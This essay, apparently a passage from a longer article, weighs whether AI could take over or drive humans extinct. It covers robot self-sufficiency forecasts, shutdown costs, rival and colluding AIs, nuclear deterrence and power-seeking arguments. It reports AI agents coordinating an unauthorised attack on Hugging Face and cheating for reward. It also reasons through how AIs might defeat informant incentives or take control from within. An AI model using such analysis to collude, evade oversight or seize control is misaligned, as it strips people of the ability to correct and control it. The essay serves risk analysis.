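Most of the people whose work keeps the data centre running will never visit Abilene:

| What the data centre needs | Work that people do | How soon a stoppage would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Extracting and piping gas, running turbines, repairing power lines | Almost at once |
| Cooling | Maintaining pumps, pipes and chillers | Within minutes of a serious failure |
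| Working servers and cables | Finding faults and replacing parts | Over weeks and months |
| Spare parts | Making them, driving lorries, loading ships | When stocks run out |
| New chips | Mining quartz, making silicon wafers, running chip factories and servicing their machines | After several years |

Although these times are rough, an AI that had seized control would need the people who run power stations long before it needed the people who make chips. It could run for years on the chips it already had, but would stop within a day without electricity.

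### How soon might AI sustain itself?

Under a test Cotra proposed in January 2026, an AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the software.

To pass the test, the AI systems would first have to maintain existing infrastructure, using robots to repair the power supply and the buildings. For a while they could run more copies by making their software more efficient. After that they would need new hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. In the long run the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic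 storms. Cotra thinks they would need to discover new science to do all this.

Her test covers deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run power stations with robots, but people still did the work. If those people died, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't expect deployment to lag behind ability by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would have strong reasons to automate and would face less regulation than businesses that sell to consumers. If their suppliers were slow to automate, the AI companies could take over the suppliers' work.

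She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and was more likely than not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the ten-year forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

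### Where do Cotra and Lee disagree?

Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are mostly about robots' bodies, especially their hands and how often the robots break down. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's robots more than poor hardware does.

Some evidence from 2026 supports her. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. The improvement came from training, which suggests that existing robot bodies can do much more with better control. But the robots still failed nearly half of these household trials, and they are far from being able to maintain a power station.

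Robots do better at a single repeated task. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the company Aitu says its robots succeed 97% of the time at separating pieces of one type of fabric for one kind of product. Its general manager adds that they still can't run a whole production flow without people. Lee expects this pattern to continue, with a specialised machine doing 95–99% of a job and a person bringing it parts and fixing it when it breaks, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

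Robots' durability may matter even more than their skill. Factories that make 3 million humanoid robots a year can sustain a population of 30 million if each robot lasts ten years, but only 3 million if each lasts one year. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains AI. Robots could work longer hours than those people, and specialised machines would do much of the work, but self-sufficiency would still be very hard to reach if the robots wore out within a year.

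Even 3 million humanoid robots a year would be a huge increase. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. Shipments grew to more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so the figures are weak evidence about industrial work. The world's supply of precision gears for the robots' joints would limit production to roughly 500,000 a year. But if demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030.

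Lee's second doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how nobody has written down. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who disappeared knew which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong when the settings are different.

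Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also expects AI to become able to learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. The first reply is stronger because this training could happen gradually, while the specialists are still there to correct mistakes. Trial and error would be slow in a chip factory, where a wafer can take months to process.

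The people an AI still needed would be spread across its supply chain. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Workers who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables also have to be on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. Robots could plausibly gain the skills that way, but each mine and cable network would still need its own machines.

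They also draw on different experiences of how quickly companies adopt new technology. Six years before the debate, Lee reported on Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he thinks maintenance and thin profits may be why. Cotra's argument about strong incentives fits AI companies and chip makers better than mines and electricity companies, which are heavily regulated in many countries and slow to replace equipment.

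Lee's median of 50 years looks too long if AI greatly speeds up engineering, since the robots he has watched were designed at a human pace. Cotra's forecast is more plausible for the skills than for the robots, which would have to become reliable and numerous and be installed throughout a global supply chain within ten years.

Cotra sees another route, in which superintelligent AI develops small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and never needs millions of humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has good evidence about this route, and it mostly makes long forecasts less certain.

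### Which kinds of takeover need self-sufficient AI?

An AI could gain control of humanity without killing everybody, and the requirements differ greatly:

| Outcome | What the AI would need | Could it still depend on human labour? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Machines that do all the work that keeps it running | No, if it is to survive |
| Control over a living human workforce | A way to keep people working and prevent successful revolt | Yes |
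| Control of key institutions | Armies, governments or companies whose staff carry out its decisions | Yes |

Cotra links self-sufficiency to extinction because an AI that killed everyone before it could manage without people would destroy itself as well. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND also lists the ability to carry on without human support among the requirements for extinction. An AI that did not plan to survive would not strictly need this ability, since it could in principle cause a catastrophe that destroyed both humanity and itself.

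A lack of capable robots could delay extinction without preventing takeover, because an AI that already had control could wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that there would be "no hurry" once people had lost control for good. Takeover also might not lead to extinction at all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that the probability of extinction is about 25% if misaligned AI takes over. He thinks keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources, and that sparing them might help it keep human allies during a transition.

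An AI that took control could use people in place of robots for physical work. Cotra describes people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras, doing unskilled physical work as the AI directs them. Lee agrees that such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts that they would put up with it.

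AI has begun to manage people on a very small scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) discusses a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Those employees can resign. An AI that ruled by force would need armed machines or human enforcers to punish people who refused to work. Human enforcers can change sides, as soldiers have in many revolutions. Armed machines would remove that weakness, and an AI would need far fewer of them than the robots needed to replace every miner and electrician.

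Controlling institutions requires even less machinery, because people already obey them. In his 2023 Understanding AI essay, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, Lee argued that an inventive AI would need help and might not control the result. His example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 how to make an atomic bomb but needed the American government to build it. President Truman then decided how to use the finished bombs. The same history also supports the opposite worry, because Truman depended entirely on physicists and engineers for the bomb, and this did not give them control over it. If an AI held Truman's position, its dependence on human experts might not give them control either.

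But Truman's power depended on a constitution, elections and officers' willingness to obey him. An AI that made a government's decisions would have similar power only while officials carried them out. If officials could still refuse and put people back in charge, the AI would have great influence but would not have taken over. To keep control permanently, it would have to make refusal impossible or too damaging to attempt.

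### How few people would an AI need?

Cotra acknowledges that self-sufficiency is a late milestone, so she also suggests tracking how many people AI systems still depend on. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, but this is not based on a count. She wants someone to map the whole production chain, record which tasks people do and measure how quickly the number falls.

An AI that needed 40 million workers would need one in every 200 people alive, which would take something like the cooperation of a large country. If it needed only 10,000, that would be one person in 800,000. Cotra thinks that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

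The workers' locations and skills matter as well as their number. Ten thousand volunteers in Texas could not keep a chip factory in Taiwan running. Cotra also asks whether the remaining workers would need their own expertise or could just follow an AI's instructions. Specialists would be harder to replace and would have more bargaining power. Lee doubts that the number of workers needed could fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything, because the last 1% of so many jobs is spread across the world.

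How long the AI must rely on people also matters. An AI that intended to replace its human workers within two years could run on existing chips and stocks of spare parts, and until then would need mostly power workers and repairers. So a takeover might become feasible well before an AI passed Cotra's test.

### Could people switch the machines off?

People control the electricity and could cut it off, which is a strong reason to doubt that a single AI system in one data centre could take control. In a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, Lee argued that the internet also depends on large staffs who constantly repair it, and that without them it would soon fail, along with any AI that relied on it. He expected any AI takeover to take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course.

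On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that takeover would be harder if people could shut the AI systems down, but he thinks a large population of them could probably protect itself against a shutdown. He presents this as speculation, and it assumes that the systems are very capable and cooperate. Without relying on that assumption, he also expects people to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly in large numbers of robots and weapons.

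The more of the world's work AI does, the more it would cost to switch it off. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If AI did 1% of the world's work, by value, a month without it would cost roughly $80 billion. If AI did half, the same month would cost more than $4 trillion, even before other businesses stopped because their suppliers or payment systems had failed. A government might accept the smaller loss on a reasonable suspicion, but it would want much stronger evidence before accepting the larger one, which might also involve shutting down hospitals and food distribution.

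One government acting alone might also be unable to shut the AI down. The United States has more than 40% of the world's data centres, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), so an American shutdown would leave most of them running. The rest might be in countries that did not suspect the AI, or that hoped to gain customers.

People who rely on AI can also lose the skills they would need after a shutdown. Lee's essay describes a 2015 attack in which hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers, because they still knew how to run the grid without computers. If AI had run the grid for fifteen years, many of those workers would have retired, and training new electricians would take years.

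At present, people could manage without AI for much longer than AI could manage without people. Humanity could lose this advantage before AI became self-sufficient, if people came to need AI as urgently as AI needs electricity. Lee's proposals would help preserve the advantage. He wants on-site workers to control critical systems on separate networks, and suggests that self-driving cars might need manual overrides. But a company that keeps trained staff for an emergency has to pay them every year, so a competitor that lays off such staff can charge less.

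## Would rivals, defences and early warnings stop it?

A hostile AI would have to beat people who had their own AI systems, some almost as capable as the attacker. If the attacker found software flaws ten times as fast as the best human team, and the defenders' AI found them nine times as fast, the attacker would be only about 11% faster than the defenders.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the scenario *AI 2027* lets the leading AI improve enormously while everybody else's abilities stay roughly the same. He reasoned that if the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit the world's buildings with protective sensors and filters by then. He prefers many local defences like these to one all-powerful AI guard, because a hostile AI could take over the guard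 and use it to attack.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly AI could prepare for any particular plan. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large in a fast takeoff, because the stronger AI might think of a plan the defenders had missed. Tom Davidson answered in the same discussion that a takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so the defenders could tolerate being six months behind.

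Each of them may be right about a different kind of contest. If both sides' factories double their output every year, a six-month lead gives the leader only 41% more output. If AI research runs at ten times today's pace, the same lead amounts to five years of progress at today's rate. Being slightly behind would therefore matter much more in computer security than in producing drones.

Somebody also has to build the defences in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the discussion why, before chatbot-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. A government that feared for its survival would presumably try harder than companies did in that case. But even a capable second-best AI protects nobody while people are using it only for other work, such as writing advertisements.

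### What if the helping AIs share the attacker's aims?

The defenders' AI is useful only if it works for the defenders. If it has the same aims as the attacker, it could design a faulty defence or dismiss a good idea as impractical. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in reply to Buterin. He pointed out that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would get their defences from the systems they needed to defend against. Demski doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

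Much depends on whether the companies' failures are connected. Suppose, for example, that each company has a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match those of the people it serves, and that any AI that isn't aligned is hostile.

| | One company | Five companies, with independent results | Five companies that all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one aligned AI | 30% | 83% | 30% |
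| Chance of at least one hostile AI | 70% | 99.8% | 70% |

If each company's success at aligning its AI is independent of the others', having more companies makes it more likely that at least one AI will side with people, but also nearly certain that at least one will be hostile. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with several closely matched companies, reaches the same conclusion without numbers and leaves open which effect would be stronger. An aligned AI would have people's help and could prove its good intentions more easily because they were real. A hostile AI could break laws without asking anyone's permission, and could concentrate on whichever field most favoured attack over defence.

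People could try to catch an AI that was holding back. Davidson suggested asking it for the 50 most promising defence projects and having human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of bad faith.

Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would draw the conclusion. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and quite possibly OpenAI would be doing none of them, but the public would not take this as proof of bad intentions. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought a company's whole staff would have much more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the staff already distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

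Davidson's test is worth running, but it works only while human experts can recognise the best ideas. It would be least useful against an AI that had far surpassed those experts, like the one in premise 1.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

No state has conquered the world, partly because others tend to unite against any state that comes close. Many different AIs might likewise prevent any one of them from taking over. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this argument a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new military technology. But he thinks it fails if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. In that case, he argues, the relevant comparison is between all the AIs and all the humans, in both numbers and resources.

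Suppose one hostile AI holds 20% of the world's power, other AIs hold 50%, and people without AI hold the remaining 30%.

| What the other AIs do | Power on the attacker's side | Power on humanity's side |
|---|---|---|
| All help people | 20% | 80% |
| Half join each side | 45% | 55% |
| All stay out of it | 20% | 30% |
| All join the attacker | 70% | 30% |

Karnofsky's reply applies to the last row, but his essay assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, so it does not show that the world would end up in that situation. Without that assumption, the balance of power is still a serious objection to premise 4.

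Disunity among AIs protects people less as AI takes over more of the world's work. If people without AI held only 5% of the power and other AIs held 75%, the attacker would hold the remaining 20%. It would then outweigh humanity by four to one even if every other AI stayed out of the conflict. People would need active help from other AIs, because the AIs' failure to unite would no longer be enough to protect them.

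### Would separate AIs work together against people?

Two AIs whose aims differ from humanity's may also have different aims from each other. One proposal would exploit this by rewarding each AI for reporting the other's plots. The forum discussion *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* includes an argument that this would fail because very capable AIs would come to reason in the same way and could predict one another's choices.

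The situation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each AI scores 3 if both keep quiet about a plot and 1 if both report it. If only one reports, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Reporting gives the higher score whatever the other AI does, so each should betray the other. But suppose an AI treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Let q be the chance that they choose alike.

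1. Keeping quiet scores 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the average is 3q.
2. Reporting scores 1 with probability q and 5 otherwise, so the average is q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q.
3. Keeping quiet is better when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, which means when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

If people raised the reward for a lone informer from 5 to 20, q would have to be above 91%. But no such reward would divide two AIs that were certain to choose alike, because neither could be the only informer. People would instead have to offer each AI more than 3 for reporting, even if both reported. That is possible as long as the AIs believe people will keep the promise. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of another's, so clever AIs might not reason this way.

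Copies of the same model are the most likely to make similar choices, and AI agents have already acted together against their developer's wishes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated an unauthorised attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes Cotra as saying that the agents often wanted to help their "peers" even when this didn't particularly benefit their own task.

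All those agents came from one company, so the incident is strong evidence about cooperation among one company's systems but weak evidence about cooperation between rivals' systems. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives a reason to expect more cooperation among one company's systems. Developers deliberately train agents to coordinate on programming projects too large for any one of them, and it would be odd if the agents learned to cooperate with people but not with each other.

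AIs from different companies would have more trouble trusting one another. A participant in the discussion *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?* observed that an AI's promises to other AIs are less believable if it plans to lie to people and break the law. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two hostile AIs cooperate only because neither can seize power alone, and each would betray the other as soon as it could.

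Such an alliance would be fragile, but it would only need to last until people had lost. Rivalry between strong powers also doesn't necessarily protect a weaker party. European empires fought one another for centuries while they colonised much of the world.

### How much time would people have?

The faster the takeoff, the less time anyone has to build a defence. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts that AI will pass quickly through human level, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. But the pace has varied between games. Computers reached master strength at chess in 1983 and took another 14 years to beat the world champion. In Go, a program first beat a professional on equal terms in 2015, and less than two years later one beat the top-ranked player. Governments could rewrite laws and retrain armies in 14 years, but probably not in two.

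In the comments on *The Problem*, one critic agreed that superintelligence would be dangerous but objected that the essay ignored what might come before it. AIs about as good as humans at software, AI research and computer security might exist for several years first. When superintelligence arrived, those AIs would already be at work, some of them perhaps on safety research, and AI companies' employees would have seen what was coming. The critic's personal judgement, not based on a model, was that three years of this would make takeover about three times less likely, reducing a 60% risk to 20%, for example.

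MIRI's side replied that even a very gradual takeoff would not remove the central problem, which is that safety measures must work the first time an AI is strong enough to overpower humanity if they fail. Someone raising a dragon in a city can learn a lot while it is small, but won't know whether the training worked until it is big enough to burn the city down.

The reply gave an example in which 24 things change between an AI too weak to take over and one strong enough to do so. Weaker systems might show early signs of 12 of those changes, and careful people might foresee half of the rest, which would still leave six surprises.

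The critic answered that conditions always differ between a test and real use, but that this alone doesn't make failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety measures would probably fail, MIRI would have to say which changes would break them and why.

We learn little about the total risk by counting the surprises unless we also have some idea how dangerous each one is. If each of the six has an independent 1% chance of defeating the safety measures, the total risk is about 6%, but if each has a 10% chance, it is about 47%.

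Another commenter compared testing cars with testing satellites. A car maker can crash near-exact copies of the cars it will sell, whereas a satellite builder can put parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove the Earth's gravity. Testing advanced AI seems closer to testing a satellite, with the added difficulty that a hostile AI has a reason to behave well during the test. The critic agreed that it would be foolish to trust an AI with great power merely because it had behaved well before it had that power.

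Extra time could still lower the risk, because people could find more of the surprises and make the remaining ones less dangerous. But it helps only if they use it, and MIRI's side doubted that AI companies would stop long enough to solve the problems they found. There may also be less time than the critic imagined. If every company doubled its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has done, three years of progress at the old rate would take 18 months.

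### Would anyone act on an early warning?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then suddenly start fighting when they see a chance to act together. Even a government that survives a first revolt may fall to a later one. The Russian monarchy put down a revolution in 1905 and had twelve years to reform before another overthrew it.

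Hostile AIs would also have to be patient, because if some attacked too early, people would learn what to look for. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. She also wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, by a route that began with taking over the AI company itself.

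Her estimate is an impression, and the second half of that route could be far harder than the first, since armies and governments can resist much more strongly than a company's computers can. But the incident does show that people who need AI to analyse the evidence against AI may be unable to tell how serious a warning is. The investigators used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse thousands of pages of records. Platformer reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

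Defenders may not know who is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted completely different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that existing capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if the attacker was an AI that had already spread so widely.

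The organisers started the scenario with the AI already widespread, so the exercises don't show how likely that is. They are better evidence that preparation has to happen before a crisis. Participants prioritised fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan that officials had agreed on in advance.

### Could an AI overcome nuclear weapons?

An AI that openly tried to conquer the world would have to deal with states that could destroy cities in return. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what superintelligence would have to do to give one state a decisive military advantage over such countries. They set out three requirements:

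- It must produce an extremely rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual one.
- It must remove the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.
- It must be stronger than every plausible coalition of armed forces and other advanced AI systems.

The second requirement is very hard to meet, because even a few surviving weapons can deter an attack. The table assumes that a defence has the same chance of stopping each warhead, whether or not it stops the others.

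| Warheads launched in retaliation | Average number that get through if the defence stops 99% | Success rate needed for a 95% chance of stopping all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Nobody could be sure of such a success rate without a real war, since the other side would not help to test the defence. Some writers still expect superintelligence to achieve it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". His reasons include much better sensors, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. The factories are a good example of how premises 1 and 2 combine, but they would take time to build and would be hard to hide.

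Rivals would have a strong motive to interfere during that time. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power that saw another state approaching such an advantage might attack the project before it was finished, despite the risk of a wider war. A state could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. The project would be difficult to hide because it would need huge amounts of electricity and computer chips.

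A lead in weapons may not be enough to control the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain that control. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, uses this case to argue that finding a way to resist a new technology usually takes less time than using it to dominate everyone. The claim is plausible as a rule, but the American monopoly is weak evidence for it because the United States had few bombs at first and did not try to conquer its rivals.

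Katzke and Futerman write about states that use AI, and an AI acting for itself would differ in two important ways. First, deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values, but an AI has no cities, and its data centres might be inside the country that wanted to retaliate. Second, the AI might never need to fight. If officials gradually handed their decisions to it, the nuclear weapons would still exist, but there would be no obvious attack to answer and perhaps nobody left with the authority to launch them.

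Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong obstacle to open conquest but offer little protection against a takeover from within. Rivalry between nuclear powers may make such a takeover more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would push states to build superintelligence before they had learned to control it. They add that the rapid progress that could give a decisive advantage would also leave the least time to develop methods of control.

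### How hard would it be to cause human extinction?

The 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity, a much more demanding test than whether it could take over. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American that the team did not ask whether an AI would try. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction, because even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team hypothesised at the outset that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

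The study concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible. None of the scenarios that the team examined could happen by accident. The AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support.

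The team thought the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four. But they found it plausible that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

The study is a useful correction to claims that a clever AI could easily kill everyone. It applies less to an AI that makes discoveries, because it examined three known threats, and a superhuman inventor might create others.

The study's reassuring findings about extinction also don't apply to takeover, which the Existential Risk Observatory points out could come long before extinction. An isolated community might survive a catastrophe that killed almost everyone else, but it couldn't stop an AI from running the world's governments and armies. Keeping AI away from critical physical systems and making its actions hard to hide would help prevent both takeover and extinction.

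## Would an AI that could take control have a reason to?

Premises 1 to 5 are about what an AI could do. If all five hold, people would share the world with something able to overpower them, but it might never try. A prediction of takeover needs three more premises:

- The AI has lasting goals, which it keeps pursuing after it finishes any single task.
- Those goals conflict with human control.
- Taking over serves the goals better than the alternatives, such as trading with people or obeying the law.

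Any of these could be false while the others are true. An AI devoted to keeping elected governments in charge would have a lasting goal but no conflict. An AI trying to make as many solar panels as possible might conflict with people over land and still find it cheaper to buy the land than to fight for it. An AI that met Carlsmith's conditions of planning and strategic awareness could weigh such options, but those abilities don't determine which one it would choose.

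### Why might almost any goal lead to power?

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, another essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses "aim" in a sense that doesn't require feelings. Deep Blue aimed for checkmate because it chose moves that fit a plan for reaching it. An AI assistant told to find a great television at a great price might choose emails and phone calls in the same way, and lying to the seller would be one of its options if that would lower the price.

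Karnofsky argues that controlling the world would help an AI achieve almost any aim, as would making sure nobody could switch it off. He also thinks training by trial and error could produce aims nobody intended. Suppose a developer rewards an AI whenever a human judge marks its answer as correct, and the judge is sometimes wrong. The AI would earn more reward by saying whatever the judge believed than by always telling the truth, so the training would favour deception.

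Philosophers call the claim about power "instrumental convergence", because very different goals lead to the same useful means. Some researchers have tried to prove it. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If agents value the states at random, being switched off would be best for only a quarter of them, and the rest would avoid it. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that under most ways of assigning values, agents do best by keeping their options open.

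In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such counting can predict what an AI will do. He replaces the switched-off state with a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If there were 97 of these and three other states, 97% of agents with random values would end up in a harmless one. Either developers could make AI safe just by adding such states, or the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad also objects that an AI gets its values from training, not at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, however many ways there are to do it.

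This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky, who relies on mistakes in training rather than on random values. Thorstad's broader criticism does apply to Karnofsky. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI would therefore seek power, and that it would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might have similar values that outweighed the usefulness of power.

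He thinks language models make this more plausible because they understand morality fairly well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently as an agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Those agents show that understanding morality isn't enough to ensure good behaviour, though they were cheating on a test, which is far from trying to rule the world.

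### How long would the goals last, and how far would they reach?

Supporters of the instrumental argument usually expect an AI to protect its goals from change, since it would be less likely to achieve a goal it no longer had. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this. Someone who no longer wants to be a pianist makes no mistake by giving up practice, and an AI that dropped a goal would likewise not be neglecting any goal it still had. If the paper is right, rationality alone doesn't make goals permanent. But a goal would only have to last long enough for the AI to take control, and training might make it last that long.

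*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios give an AI one overriding goal, whereas people have many values and language models learn from texts that express many. Learning from such texts makes a single-minded AI less likely, and an AI with mixed values might leave people in charge because one of its values favors doing so. But this is only limited reassurance, because human dictators have mixed values too.

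Whether an AI would have a reason to take control may depend largely on how much it tries to achieve. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, contrasts an AI that gives advice about one share purchase within the next minute with an AI that tries to make as much money as possible, without any limit of time or method. The first would have little reason to control civilisation, but doing so might help the second a great deal. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals.

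Bales also distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. The instrumental argument is about the first kind, which one party can often gain without taking it from others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets richer while patients get healthier. An AI would have two reasons to seek power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that a weak AI couldn't get such power, and a sufficiently advanced one might not need it, since it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people. Only an AI between those extremes would have both the ability and the motive to dominate people.

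Such an AI might exist only briefly, or never. But an AI with no interest in dominating people could still harm them by taking land, energy or materials they needed. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the instrumental argument but thinks it often predicts little. Most real choices open some options and close others, so nobody can tell which choice gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent satisfied with most outcomes mainly needs the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please needs the power to bring about a few rare outcomes. The argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because it could then bring about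 almost any outcome it preferred.

The criticisms are therefore least reassuring in the case described by premises 1 to 5, where the AI would probably win. Even then, Tarsney allows that an AI might do very well without seizing power, or might lose a great deal by trying. The prediction then depends on how well the AI could do peacefully.

### Could trade and law pay better than conflict?

War is expensive even for the winner, so countries often buy from their neighbours instead of conquering them. Bales thinks an AI might prefer trade for the same reason, especially if people had other AI systems on their side.

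Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, develops this idea with an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI cares nothing for human welfare. Thompson makes it harder to restrain in each of four cases:

| Situation | What restrains the AI | When the restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Being punished would cost it more than paying for the zinc | Punishing the AI costs people more than putting up with the theft |
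| The AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals | If it takes too much, people will move their production to a rival | The AI puts too little weight on the future |
| One AI dominates and people can't escape | If it takes everything now, people will produce less for it to take later | The AI puts too little weight on the future |
| A dominant AI has only one chance to take anything | People produce only what they need to survive until the AI pays in advance | The AI won't wait for delivery, so it ignores people and they stay poor |

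Suppose the dominant AI could seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year and only 10 tonnes in each later year, because people would have little reason to keep mining. It could instead tax them 40 tonnes every year. Let δ be how much the AI values a tonne next year compared with a tonne now.

1. Taxing is worth 40 ÷ (1 − δ).
2. Seizing everything is worth 100 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ).
3. Taxing is better when δ is above 60/90, or about 0.67.

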